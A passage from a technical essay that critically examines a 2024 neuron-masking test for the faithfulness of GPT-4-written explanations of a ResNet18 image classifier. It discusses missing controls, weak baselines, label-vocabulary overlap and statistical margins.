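In the example, the argument starts from the measured drops of 0.41 and 0.18. If masking only removes contributions, the difference between the drops comes from what the neurons contributed. If a larger effect means more reliance, the network relied more on the neurons that A's reader picked. Those neurons' labels connect them to water, mountains and a shoreline. A's higher score can be credited to A if its reader picked them because A mentioned those things, and B's lower score is fair if B's reader had the same opportunity. The conclusion follows only if all five premises hold, at least roughly.

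A wrong label would not show up in the result, because readers find neurons by matching words. The probability would fall just the same even if the explanation's statement about water were false.

The argument needs a premise about the reader's choice because the test involves a person. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human judgement of explanations to measure faithfulness. They argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. In the masking test, the reader has a more limited role and never rates the explanation. The score comes from the classifier's output.

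The reader's own beliefs can still influence the choice of neurons. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when a language model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would trust the model at the right moments and do better at their task, though the highlighted words have nothing to do with how the model decided. Something similar could happen in the masking test if the "explanation" were only "this is a lakeside". A reader would probably pick "water" from the list, and if the water neurons mattered, the probability would fall. The text would then score well though it contains no information about how the network reached its decision.

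Another difficulty with masking is that neurons may not contribute independently of one another. Jacovi and Goldberg say that tests that erase parts of the input assume each part contributes independently, though they don't endorse that assumption. Suppose two neurons both respond to water, and masking either one lowers "lakeside" by only 0.02, to 0.60, but masking both lowers it to 0.30. A reader who picks only one of them would see the small drop, even though the decision relied heavily on water.

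Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, describe a case where this kind of redundancy may have affected the findings. Masking neurons one at a time had suggested that neurons specialised in particular classes were no more important than others, and perhaps less so, but when researchers masked many neurons together, the specialised ones seemed mildly useful. The masking test partly addresses this problem by masking up to five neurons together, although a sixth could still compensate for the masked ones.

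Leavitt and Morcos also point out that training adjusts all of a network's neurons to work together. Masking one afterwards therefore cannot show whether the network had to learn that kind of neuron. This is a serious limitation for research on how networks learn, but it matters less here because an explanation of a single decision describes only the trained network.

### What would count against an explanation

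Leavitt and Morcos argue that research on explaining networks relies too much on claims that no result could contradict. They show how to fix this by improving one hypothesis in stages. The claim that neurons specialised in a feature are "the foundation" of a network can't be tested, because nobody has specified what the network would do if the claim were false. The claim that such neurons exist is testable, but confirming it proves little. A better hypothesis is that masking these neurons will reduce the network's accuracy.

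Their strongest version predicts that masking a neuron will cause a loss on pictures that contain its feature, in proportion to how specialised the neuron is. If a neuron responds to curves, for example, masking it should do the most damage on round objects. This version also includes a competing possibility, that the feature is spread over many neurons, in which case removing their shared pattern of activity should do more damage than masking single neurons.

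The hypotheses behind the masking test can be ranked in the same way. "The explanation reflects the decision" is too vague to test by itself. "Masking the neurons it names lowers the probability of the predicted class" is testable but weak, because damage to a network often does this too. Wojciechowski and colleagues used a stricter version, in which the probability must fall further than it does with a rival explanation. An explanation fails this test if its mean drop and flip rate are no higher than the rival's for the same pictures and the same number of masked neurons.

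This comparison depends on how good the rival explanation is, since a poor explanation may still beat a worse one. For a fixed baseline, the researchers could mask the same number of neurons drawn at random from the same list, or neurons picked by someone who knew only the predicted class. If readers of the full explanation did no better than this baseline, the text would have added nothing useful to the class name.

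An experiment on heat maps shows why such a control is useful. Leavitt and Morcos recount that Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced all of a network's weights with random ones and found that many heat-map methods still gave nearly the same picture. The maps often resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any access to the network. People notice edges, so the maps looked sensible whether or not they reflected the model. In the masking test, a reader who knows only the class name would be the equivalent of the edge detector.

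Some results, such as a negative drop, would count against an explanation even without a rival explanation. If the explanation gives water as a reason for "lakeside" and masking the water neuron raises the probability of "lakeside" from 0.62 to 0.70, that neuron was lowering the probability.

Another would come from reversing the test. Jacovi and Goldberg describe experiments that erase whatever an explanation ranks as least relevant and expect the decision to stay the same. Here the researchers could mask the neurons the reader did not choose. If "lakeside" then lost more probability than it did when the reader's choices were masked, the explanation must have missed something important, provided the reader had followed it correctly. Wojciechowski and colleagues reversed the test for pictures by having people cover everything except the parts an explanation mentioned, but they report no equivalent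 for neurons.

A bad result can also have causes other than a bad explanation. In the invented example, the probability stopped falling once the reader of B moved on to boats. Perhaps the network didn't use boats, and B was wrong to mention them. But MILAN could also have given the label "boats" to the wrong neuron, or the reader could have chosen the less important of two neurons with similar labels. Or a second boat neuron could have made up for the loss of the first.

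Jacovi and Goldberg discuss a related test of whether a method gives similar explanations for similar inputs and decisions. A few counterexamples are enough to show that a method fails, but proving that it always passes would take an enormous number of cases. Masking does not give as clear a disproof for any one picture. Using many pictures reduces the effect of a reader's occasional slips, but not of systematic problems such as poor labels.

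### What the paper does not report

Wojciechowski and colleagues describe the neuron-masking experiment in one short paragraph, with graphs for different numbers of masked neurons. They do not report how they drew up the list of neurons, which layer the neurons came from, what value they set the masked neurons to, how many pictures and readers they used, or how much the readers agreed.

The comparison could depend heavily on which neurons were in the list. If it contained only the ten neurons with the highest relevance scores, the same ten used for the pipeline's own explanation, any five a reader picked would be among the top ten. If it contained all 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer, five random picks would include only about 0.1 of the top ten on average. The pipeline's explanation would then have a large advantage, because GPT-4 wrote it from the top ten neurons' labels. The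 order of the list also matters, because if the researchers sorted it by relevance, readers who started at the top would do well with any explanation.

The only hint about which layer the neurons are in is the mention of "the last layer" in GPT-4's prompt. A filter near the start of the network feeds every layer after it, so masking five early neurons may disrupt the network much more than masking five late ones. If the list included neurons from different layers, readers might have caused more damage by choosing early ones, regardless of what was in the explanation.

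The masking value can also change the size of the effect. The water neuron averaged 2.0 on the lake photograph. Replacing its output with zero takes 1.0 off the logit and lowers the probability from 0.62 to 0.38, as calculated above. If the neuron's average over all pictures is 1.5, replacing its output with that average takes only 0.25 off the logit, and the probability falls to 0.56. The same neuron in the same picture therefore produces a drop of 0.24 or 0.06, depending on a choice the paper does not mention.

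Without the number of pictures, nobody can calculate the margin of error. For a flip rate $r$ over $N$ independent pictures, the 95% margin is roughly

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{N}}$$

At a flip rate of 0.5, the margin is about 0.14 either way with 50 pictures and 0.04 with 500. The true margin is probably wider, because one reader's choices for several pictures are likely to be correlated.

The paper does give such numbers for its other experiments, but they don't apply to the neuron-masking test. Ten people, five of them experts who had published on explainable AI, each rated 30 explanations for qualities such as fluency and how convincing they were. Their agreement was 0.53 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A separate test of the explanations' stability used 500 pictures from ten classes.

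Agreement between readers matters because the test uses one person's choice of neurons to measure the explanation. If one reader of the "lakeside" explanation picks a neuron labelled "water" and another picks one labelled "the ocean", the measured drop depends partly on who read it. Having at least two people read each explanation would show how large this effect is.

Wojciechowski and colleagues print the full instructions for another task, in which people covered the reasons for a prediction with white rectangles. Participants could use any number of rectangles but cover no more than half the picture, and if the reasons took up more space than that, they were to cover the most important ones. The paper gives no comparable instructions for picking neurons, so it is unclear whether readers also saw the photograph, or what they were supposed to do when an explanation mentioned nothing on the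 list. That would have happened more often with a one-line caption than with a text that GPT-4 had written from the labels.

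## What the 2024 experiment found

Wojciechowski and colleagues explained their ResNet18's predictions on ImageNet's validation pictures, because the correct labels for the test pictures are not public. Readers of the explanations picked which neurons to mask. Masking changed the predicted class for about two thirds of the pictures when readers used the pipeline's explanations, and for about one fifth when readers used either of the rival explanations.

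### Masking the neurons

| Explanation | Flip rate | Mean probability drop |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Show, Attend and Tell | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| NLX-GPT | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In their abstract, Wojciechowski and colleagues call masking with their explanations "three times more effective". This refers to the flip rate, which was 3.3 times that of Show, Attend and Tell and 3.5 times that of NLX-GPT. The body of the paper also gives a figure of five times for the probability drop. The printed drops give ratios of 5.7 and 4.9, but these are sensitive to rounding because the baselines' drops are so small. A drop printed as 0.06 could be between 0.055 and 0.065, so the first ratio could be between about 5.2 and 6.3. Rounding affects the differences less. The pipeline's flip rate was 46 or 47 percentage points higher than the baselines', and its probability drop was 0.27 or 0.28 larger.

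As the researchers masked more neurons, the flip rate kept rising and the probability kept falling with the pipeline's explanations, but with the baselines the probability fell slightly after the first neuron and hardly at all after that.

Wojciechowski and colleagues attribute that first small drop to classes that depend heavily on a single pattern. If the class is "sea", for example, a reader will choose the neuron labelled "water" regardless of the explanation. They conclude that readers learned very little from the baselines about how the network had decided.

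If they are right, some of the pipeline's effect must also come from easy guesses, since its readers could pick "water" for "sea" too. The baselines' drop of 0.06 or 0.07 is then a rough estimate of the effect of guessing, which leaves about 0.27 attributable to the pipeline's text. The estimate is rough because a misleading caption could also have steered readers away from a good guess.

A simpler possible cause of the flat curves is that some readers stopped picking neurons early. For a picture classified as "library", Show, Attend and Tell produced "A bookshelf filled with lots of books", while the pipeline's explanation mentioned shelves, books, text, grids and several shapes. A reader of the caption might have stopped after one or two neurons. If the researchers carried the last value forward for such readers, the curve would level off even if a third or fourth neuron from the list would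 have mattered. The paper does not report how many neurons readers picked for each method.

### Covering parts of the picture

In the first of two companion tests, people used white rectangles to cover the parts of the picture an explanation mentioned. In the second, they covered everything else. If the explanation is faithful, the first test should produce many flips and the second few.

| Explanation | Flip rate, parts covered | Drop, parts covered | Flip rate, only those parts visible | Drop, only those parts visible |
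|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Show, Attend and Tell | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| NLX-GPT | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.40 |

The pipeline did best in both tests, but its lead was smaller when parts of the picture were covered than when neurons were masked. Its flip rate after covering was 1.5 times that of NLX-GPT and 1.8 times that of Show, Attend and Tell. The baselines also did much better in the covering test than in the neuron test. Covering what NLX-GPT mentioned changed 60% of predictions, while masking the neurons its readers picked changed 19%. Its explanations evidently often pointed to parts of the picture that mattered, even though readers could not use them to find influential neurons. Some of the pipeline's larger lead in the neuron test may therefore come from its explanations sharing wording with the neuron list.

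Both picture tests also favour explanations that mention a lot of the picture. The pipeline's text for a coral reef described water covering the entire image. In the first test, someone following it literally would cover as much as the rules allowed, which would probably change the prediction. In the second, there would be nothing left to cover, so the prediction would stay the same. The text would do well in both tests without identifying anything specific. Wojciechowski and colleagues do not report how much of the picture people covered for each method. Covering random areas of the same size would have shown how much the choice of area mattered.

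Even with the pipeline's explanations, two thirds of predictions changed when everything the explanation mentioned was still visible. Either the explanations left out evidence the network needed, or the white rectangles disrupted the prediction. Comparing the three methods is more informative than the rates themselves, because all three were tested with the same white rectangles.

Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, raise a different objection to tests in which people mark the regions an explanation refers to. Covering a snake's body hides almost the same pixels as covering its scaly texture, so the test can't show which of the two the classifier used. The test also works poorly for explanations about how parts of a picture relate to each other, since there is no single place to cover. Masking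 neurons avoids the first problem if the body and the texture activate different neurons and the labels are accurate enough to tell those neurons apart.

Wojciechowski and colleagues also reran their pipeline on pictures with parts covered. On average, 78% of the neurons in the record changed, with a median of 90%. Each record lists ten neurons, so at least nine changed for at least half of the pictures.

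This should happen if the record depends on the evidence in the picture, but it would also happen if the predicted class changed. The pipeline explains whichever class the network currently predicts, and covering the parts the explanation mentioned usually changed that class. A new class would normally involve different neurons. The figure would be more useful if it covered only pictures whose predicted class stayed the same, but the paper does not report those separately.

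### What people thought of the explanations

The ten raters scored the explanations from 1 to 5. These are the averages:

| Quality | Pipeline | Show, Attend and Tell | NLX-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 4.17 | 4.17 | 3.46 |
| Easy to understand | 3.71 | 4.32 | 3.65 |
| Convincing | 3.07 | 2.08 | 2.25 |
| Gives insight into the decision | 3.17 | 1.94 | 2.21 |
| Overall quality | 3.00 | 2.03 | 2.21 |

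As in the masking results, the pipeline was well ahead in the ratings of how convincing and insightful its explanations were, and the two baselines were close together. Show, Attend and Tell's explanations were the easiest to understand, but masking the neurons its readers chose had little effect.

Experts saw a larger difference in insight than non-experts did. They rated the pipeline 3.40 and the captions 1.74, while non-experts rated them 2.94 and 2.14. Perhaps experts are better at recognising that a caption contains no information about the classifier. Or they may have been impressed by a text that mentions what "the model" detected and where, as they would expect a real explanation to do.

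The agreement adds little evidence that the explanations are faithful. Wojciechowski and colleagues say that the question about insight measures only whether people feel they understand the model. With three methods, the same one would come first on two unrelated measures a third of the time. The pipeline's scores for convincingness and insight were also close to the middle of the scale, so people preferred its explanations without finding them especially good.

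### How large the effect is

The paper reports significance tests for the ratings but not for masking. A Friedman test, which compares several methods by their ranks, found differences on every measure (p < 0.001). A follow-up test confirmed the pipeline's lead on convincingness, insight and overall quality at the 5% level, but found no significant difference in fluency between the pipeline and Show, Attend and Tell.

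The number of pictures in the neuron test is unknown, but the published rates give a clue. If each rate is a simple share of pictures and the methods had equal numbers of pictures, the 0.20 and 0.19 for the two baselines must differ by at least one picture. After rounding, the two shares can be at most 0.02 apart, so there must have been at least about 50 pictures. With 50 pictures per method, the 95% margin for the difference between 0.66 and 0.20 would be roughly

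$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.66 \times 0.34}{50} + \frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{50}} \approx 0.17$$

Chance is unlikely to explain the observed difference of 0.46. The true margin of error could be wider, but it would have to be almost three times as wide to include zero. The more serious doubts are about what caused the difference.

The classifier's accuracy of 41.4% is a concern, since a well-trained ResNet18 reaches about 70%. Wojciechowski and colleagues reply that high accuracy was not their goal, and the test does not need correct predictions. But a poorly trained network may make many predictions with low confidence, and those are easy to flip. A better-trained network might give lower flip rates for all three methods, and nobody knows whether the ratio between them would stay the same.

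The predictions cannot all have been weak, however. Covering the parts the pipeline mentioned lowered the class's probability by 0.46 on average, and a class can't lose more probability than it started with, so the average starting probability for those pictures was at least 0.46. If the pictures in the neuron test were similar, the drop of 0.34 was at most about three quarters of the original probability.

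Another of the paper's experiments, a stability test, shows how easily this network's predictions change. The researchers added random noise to the 500 pictures. The stronger noise, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, changed 81% of predictions, with an average drop of 0.255. This noise was not based on any explanation, yet it changed more predictions than masking the neurons readers chose using the pipeline's explanations, though the average drop was smaller.

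A flip rate of 0.66 is thus not impressive in itself. But noise of that strength disturbs every part of the picture and almost certainly every neuron, while the readers' choices removed no more than five neurons. The baselines are a better comparison. In those, masking up to five neurons from the list usually left the prediction unchanged, so the pipeline's readers must have found more influential ones. The paper does not test masking the five neurons with the highest relevance scores, with no reader involved. That would have shown how much of the possible effect remained after the translation into text and back.

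The noise experiment also measured how much the explanations changed, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short word sequences two texts share. Explanations of the same picture with and without noise scored 41 when the noise was light and 31 when it was heavy. Explanations of pictures from different classes scored 26, so an explanation under heavy noise was only slightly more similar to the original than one for a picture from another class. Since heavy noise also changed most predictions, a faithful explanation should have changed too.

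Beating NLX-GPT on faithfulness is also a modest achievement. NLX-GPT was trained on human-written examples, and its first author, Fawaz Sammani, later called explanations from such models unfaithful in *Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2025).

Wojciechowski and colleagues say that their method's explanations are more faithful than earlier ones but not completely faithful, and that people should treat the results with caution. They mention the errors of MILAN and relevance propagation, and the social biases that language models can carry from their training data. These limitations all concern the explanations, and the paper does not discuss the limits of the masking test, such as its reliance on a single, rather inaccurate network.

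### Later use of the test

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the neuron-masking test or used it again with human readers. The results in the first table therefore rest on one experiment by the team that developed the winning method.

In *WeNLEX*, Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira (2026) reused the covering test on a classifier that checks chest X-rays for several conditions. They replaced the human participants with CheXagent, a model that can mark the region of an X-ray that a sentence refers to. Their method, WeNLEX, learns from as few as five human-written explanations per diagnosis. They compared it with a model trained on a human-written explanation for every example.

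Covering the marked regions changed 91.5% of decisions for the version of WeNLEX that explains an existing classifier, 95.7% for a version trained together with its classifier, and 97.6% for the fully trained comparison model. The comparison model had the highest rate even though Rio-Torto and colleagues consider its kind of explanation unfaithful because it imitates human annotators. They may be wrong about that, or CheXagent may have marked larger regions for that model's explanations. The three figures also come from three separately trained classifiers, some of which may change their decisions more easily than others. All the rates were above 90%, which left the test little room to distinguish between methods.

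A second result suggests that the covering test depends mostly on the locations an explanation names. Rio-Torto and colleagues trained another version of WeNLEX to write for people without medical training. Its explanations' score for mentioning the right clinical evidence fell from 9.4 to 4.0, partly because the scoring program had not been trained on non-medical language. The flip rate only fell from 91.5% to 91.4%. The researchers suggest that the simplified texts still described locations in much the same way, so CheXagent could find the right regions even when the findings were worded vaguely.

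Other researchers have built similar explanation methods without using the masking test. In *LLEXICORP*, Kůr, Bajger and colleagues (2025) also find influential filters by relevance propagation, name them and have a language model write the explanation. They evaluated the method by asking 21 volunteers about eight pictures. In 75% of the answers, the volunteers agreed that the summaries helped them understand the prediction.

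One of their examples shows what such a questionnaire can miss. For a picture classified as "cheeseburger", the third most relevant filter responded to wooden sticks and matchsticks. The language model's explanation was that the filter had recognised the French fries in the picture, and that fries are often served with cheeseburgers. This explanation sounds convincing, but nobody masked the filter to see whether the probability of "cheeseburger" would fall.

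Yamauchi and colleagues score explanations by calculation instead of relying on a reader. They translate a phrase such as "orange mottled plumage" into a direction in the network's internal features, then measure how quickly the logit of the predicted class rises as the features move in that direction. On a ResNet18, the top phrase from their method, FaithTrace, scored 0.161 on average. An older method that picks phrases by their similarity to the picture scored 0.024, and 44% of its phrases had negative scores, meaning that moving towards them lowered the logit. A phrase chosen at random scored −0.088.

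This avoids the problem of readers guessing from the class name, but FaithTrace was bound to do well because it chooses its phrases by the same score that the evaluation uses. The same team's previous method, introduced in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026), scored 0.062. It starts from the six neurons that contributed most to the prediction, much as the 2024 pipeline starts from ten. It does not choose phrases by their effect on the logit, so its lead over the similarity-based method is better evidence that starting from influential neurons helps.

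Researchers still mask neurons inside the network when no written explanation is involved. *NeurFlow* (2025) uses an algorithm to choose groups of neurons and measures how much the prediction changes when they are masked. For "bald eagle" and "great white shark", masking the neurons it chose changed the probabilities substantially, while masking those chosen by a rival algorithm had no effect. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the flip rate and the loss of confidence in the original prediction, the same two measures as the 2024 experiment. It also reports the margin between the correct class and its strongest competitor, which can show that a prediction has become less secure before it flips.

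## What the reader and the baseline explanations contribute to the result

Masking the neurons that readers chose changed 66% of predictions when they used the pipeline's explanations and about 20% when they used either baseline's. This gap is evidence for the pipeline's explanations only if readers chose neurons based on the explanations, and if those given the baseline explanations had a reasonable chance of finding the right neurons. The second condition is doubtful because of how the baselines work.

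### Two rivals without access to the classifier

Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015), in *Show, Attend and Tell*, built an image-captioning model from two networks. A convolutional network called VGG turns the picture into a grid of 14 × 14 positions and describes each position with 512 numbers. A second network then writes the caption one word at a time. Before each word $t$, it gives every position $i$ a weight $\alpha_{ti}$ and takes a weighted average of the descriptions $a_i$:

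$$\hat z_t = \sum_{i=1}^{196} \alpha_{ti}\, a_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{196} \alpha_{ti} = 1$$

It computes the next word from this average, the previous word and a running memory of the sentence. When that word is "boat", most of the weight is usually on the positions that contain the boat.

The weights show which part of the picture influenced each word, but this describes the captioning model, not ResNet18. VGG and ResNet18 both learned from ImageNet, so they probably respond to many of the same patterns, but they are separate networks, and a filter in one has no counterpart in the other. The captioning model doesn't receive the predicted class, so it would write the same caption whether ResNet18 had classified the picture as "lakeside" or "school bus". For a picture that ResNet18 classified as "cradle", it described a black and white photo of a guitar case.

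NLX-GPT normally explains its own answers. In *NLX-GPT*, Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis (2022) combined an image network with a small version of the language model GPT-2. Given a picture and a question, the model writes an answer and a reason as one continuous text. It learned first from captions and then from explanations written by people, including a set for 33,000 questions and answers about photographs. Sammani and colleagues call the model faithful because the same network produces the answer and the reason. Even if that is right, the argument does not apply when the answer comes from ResNet18.

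Wojciechowski and colleagues show three of NLX-GPT's explanations, and two of them explain an answer that ResNet18 did not give. When ResNet18 answered "cradle", NLX-GPT explained "bathroom" by citing a sink and a toilet. When ResNet18 answered "volcano", NLX-GPT explained "mountain". Someone who searched the list for sinks and toilets could hardly have found the neurons behind "cradle".

The researchers could have improved both baselines. Sammani and colleagues point out that users can add another model's answer to the question, and NLX-GPT will then explain that answer. This would have prevented mismatches such as "bathroom". Xu and colleagues note that their captioning model could in principle work with any image network, so it could have used ResNet18's own activation maps. The maps would have indicated which neurons were active, though not how much each contributed to the predicted class.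 The 2024 paper mentions neither change.

A later experiment confirms that NLX-GPT's text depends little on the classifier. Sammani and Deligiannis used NLX-GPT as a baseline for several classifiers and measured how well its explanations matched the pictures. The score was 28.53 for all five classifiers in their main comparison, as it would be if NLX-GPT gave the same explanations for each one.

The 2024 comparison is therefore useful to someone choosing between the pipeline and an existing text generator. It is weaker evidence that the pipeline explains decisions well, because neither baseline received any information about the neurons that readers of its explanations had to find.

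### The vocabulary problem

GPT-4 wrote the pipeline's explanations from MILAN's labels, and readers picked neurons from a list that used the same labels. The published explanations keep much of the labels' wording. Those for "wall clock" and "cradle" both mention an indent "in an hourglass shape", and four of the six mention straight features. Hardly anyone would describe a cradle that way, so the phrase almost certainly comes from a label. A reader who sees the phrase on the list can pick that neuron without understanding the phrase.

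Readers of the baseline explanations had to work out which neuron labels matched the text. The bookshelf caption might lead someone to a neuron labelled "books", but probably not to the "grids" or "cubed objects" mentioned in the pipeline's text for the same picture.

Part of this advantage is deserved, because if a network responds to strange patterns, an accurate description of its decision will contain strange phrases. But the pipeline's score benefits from both the information in its explanations and their use of the same words as the list, and the test cannot separate these two effects. If GPT-4 had replaced every label with a loose synonym, the explanations would have contained about the same information, but readers would probably have found fewer of the neurons.

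Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe a similar problem with language models. A natural language autoencoder has a "verbalizer", which turns a model's internal activations into English, and a "reconstructor", which turns the English back into activations. Training favours text from which the reconstructor can recover the original activations. Šekrst and Geld argue that a successful recovery shows only that the text identifies the activations, and that the text could still be wrong about what the activations do.

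The reader in the masking test has much the same role as the reconstructor, since a good score requires only that the reader recover the right neurons from the text. Masking also shows that those neurons affected the prediction, but not that they respond to the patterns in the explanation.

### Four cases

Some imaginary explanations show what the test can and cannot detect.

A reader given only the class name "lakeside" already has a good idea of what to look for. In the sample lakeside record from GPT-4's prompt, only five of the ten labels suit a lake, and the sample explanation mentions at least four of them. Most people would probably pick those five without the explanation, so reading it would hardly change their choice.

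The 2024 results offer some evidence that naming the correct class is not enough for masking to change the prediction. NLX-GPT's explanation for "library" named the correct class and mentioned books, but masking based on NLX-GPT's explanations changed only 19% of predictions overall. The evidence is weak because NLX-GPT named the wrong class for other pictures, and nobody knows how often.

An explanation can also reveal the class without naming it. Sammani and colleagues asked a language model to work out the answer to a question from NLX-GPT's explanation, without seeing the answer or the picture. On one set of questions, it matched NLX-GPT's answer or the correct one about 78% of the time, compared with 86% when given explanations written by people. In their example, a long neck and black spots point to a giraffe. A reader in the masking test would make the same inference and might then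 pick any neurons that suit giraffes.

**Shuffled labels.** Suppose someone swaps two labels, so that the water neuron is now called "dogs". If the swap affects both the list and the explanation, the reader still finds the water neuron by matching words, so the probability of "lakeside" falls as before. If the swap affects only the explanation, the reader picks the real dog neuron and the probability should barely change. (GPT-4 would have to stop removing labels that do not fit, or it would leave the dogs out.)

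**A persuasive guess.** A writer who knows nothing about the classifier could explain every "lakeside" prediction by water, a shoreline and boats. If the classifier actually relied on the sky, masking the water neurons would have little effect and this explanation would rightly get a low score. Averages can hide such failures, however. Suppose the classifier uses typical patterns for 80 pictures out of 100, and masking them causes a drop of 0.35. For the other 20 it uses a shortcut, and masking the typical patterns causes a drop of only 0.03. The writer's average is then

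$$0.8 \times 0.35 + 0.2 \times 0.03 = 0.286$$

An explanation that also identified the shortcuts might average 0.35, which is fairly close to the writer's score even though the writer missed every shortcut. Reporting the scores for pictures with unusual reasons separately would help.

An explanation could consist only of neuron numbers, such as "neurons 12, 87, 301, 411 and 509 contributed most". If it is correct, readers will mask the right neurons and the score will be very high, but they won't learn whether the classifier used water, sky or something else. The explanation is faithful in the narrow sense that it correctly reports which parts of the network mattered, yet it is useless to most people. The pipeline's oddest phrases may work in the same way, as identifiers that readers can match but not interpret.

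### The missing controls

The 2024 experiment lacks the random and class-name baselines suggested earlier, and these cases point to several more. For each baseline, researchers would mask the same number of neurons in the same pictures as for the full explanation, then compare the results.

| Who or what picks the neurons | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| A random draw from the same list | Whether readers do better than chance |
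| A reader who knows only the predicted class | How much the text adds to general knowledge |
| A reader given the explanation of another picture of the same class | Whether the text describes this decision or only the class |
| A reader given the explanation with its labels shuffled | Whether readers follow the text |
| A reader given a paraphrase that avoids the labels' wording | How much depends on matching words |
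| The relevance scores, with no reader | How much is lost in writing and reading the text |

The random control is common in research that masks neurons. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) examined an audio model and found 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz. Masking them affected the model's classifications more than masking 26 random neurons did. The researchers ran the same comparison on 22 neurons shared by angry and happy speech.

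Random masking may do very little. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024) studied CLIP, a model that connects pictures with text, and measured each neuron's effect on the output through later layers. Any given neuron had a significant effect for fewer than 2% of pictures. If the same were true of ResNet18, and neurons acted independently, the chance that at least one of five random neurons mattered for a picture would be at most about $1 - 0.98^5$, or 10%. This is only a rough guide because CLIP has a different structure. Random masking would do more damage if the list contained only the ten most relevant neurons.

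Suppose that masking five neurons causes an average drop of 0.02 when they are picked at random, 0.15 when readers who know only the class pick them, and 0.20 when readers pick them using an explanation of another picture from that class. The drop is 0.34 when readers have the full explanation, which is the only figure here that isn't invented, and 0.45 when the neurons with the five highest relevance scores are masked. Then only 0.14 of the pipeline's 0.34 drop, less than half, would come from information about the particular picture, and another 0.11 would have been lost between the relevance scores and the reader's choice. The subtraction is crude, because these influences need not add up, but it would give a much better idea of what the text contributes than a comparison with unrelated captions can.

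The relevance scores do not set a strict upper limit on the drop. If readers caused a larger drop than masking the five highest-scoring neurons does, the scores would probably be inaccurate.

### Rules against relying on human judgement

Jacovi and Goldberg offer three guidelines for testing faithfulness beyond their earlier advice against relying on human judgement and correct answers. Researchers should make clear whether they are testing faithfulness or plausibility. They should not infer from a model's design that its explanations are faithful, so there is good reason to be wary of NLX-GPT's claim. They also should not measure faithfulness by how well people perform a task with the help of an explanation.

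A defender of the masking test can argue strongly that it satisfies the rule against human judgement, because the reader only selects neurons and the classifier determines the outcome. The argument is weaker against the rule on user performance, since finding influential neurons is itself a task that people can do well or badly. Jacovi and Goldberg object that such performance improves whenever plausibility is correlated with what researchers measure. That correlation probably exists here. Classifiers often do use water to recognise lakes, so an explanation that merely sounds right will often lead the reader to neurons that matter. The class-name control would measure this effect.

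Jacovi and Goldberg also discuss forward simulation, a test in which people see the input and the explanation and predict the model's decision. In the masking test, people instead predict which parts of the network the decision depends on. This is harder to guess from the picture, at least when the list is long and contains several plausible labels. But in both tests some people will do well without an explanation, so researchers have to measure how well people do without one.

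### Can people predict how a neuron will behave?

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) included such a control. They used InceptionV1, another network trained on ImageNet, and treated each whole filter as a neuron. For each neuron, they took a picture that activated it strongly and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered. One square reduced the neuron's activation as much as possible, and the other as little as possible. Participants chose which copy activated the neuron more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

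Most participants first saw nine reference images showing what activated the neuron. Some groups saw feature visualizations, which are synthetic images optimised to activate the neuron. Others saw ordinary photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch. A control group saw no reference images. Each group had 50 participants, recruited online, who each answered 18 main questions.

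| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67% |
| Photographs | 67% |
| Mixed | 67% |
| Blurred photographs | 66% |
| None | 60% |

People in the control group, who had no information about the neuron, scored 60%, so the reference images account for only about seven points of the improvement from 50% to 67%. That seven-point difference was statistically significant, but the differences among the four kinds of image were not. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored between 62% and 73%, only slightly better than the other participants, so inexperience does not explain the low scores.

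Simple rules worked nearly as well as the images. Choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden was correct 63% of the time, and so was choosing the copy in which the square covered the more uniform area. Participants' answers agreed most closely with a third rule, based on a program that predicts where people look, so they seem to have relied partly on what stood out in the picture. A reader who picks "water" because it is the obvious feature of a lake would be doing something similar.

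The participants also disagreed with each other a good deal. Average Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.14 for pairs who had seen synthetic images and 0.33 for pairs who had seen photographs. If readers in the masking test disagree as much, a score based on one reader per explanation will be unreliable.

Zimmermann and colleagues asked participants only how a change in the picture affects a neuron. A reader in the masking test also needs to know how a change in the neuron affects the predicted class. Someone could predict the neuron's response very well and still not know whether the neuron matters for "lakeside". The participants also saw images instead of labels.

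Later researchers have tested both connections without human participants. Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image generator to remove the object named in a neuron's label while leaving the rest of the scene unchanged. In one example, removing or altering a barometer reduced the activation of the neuron with that label. This is good evidence that the label describes something the neuron responds to, but it does not show whether the neuron affects any decision.

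*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) measured how well a network kept its behaviour when predicted neuron activations replaced the real ones. A program predicted each neuron's activation from its explanation. Perfect predictions would score 1, and using the neuron's average activation every time would score 0. Existing methods scored at most 0.02, and the best new one scored 0.07, so the explanations of single neurons contained very little of the information needed to reproduce what those neurons do. The masking test is easier, because a reader only has to identify a neuron, not predict how active it will be.

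### Fairer rivals

Several newer methods base their text on the internal state of the classifier they explain. One, by Sammani and Deligiannis, uses no human-written explanations. It first trains a small network to turn a class name into the classifier's weights for that class, which takes about ten seconds. The small network can then turn any sentence into numbers comparable with the classifier's internal features for a picture. GPT-2 writes the explanation word by word, and the method steers it towards sentences that match the picture's features.

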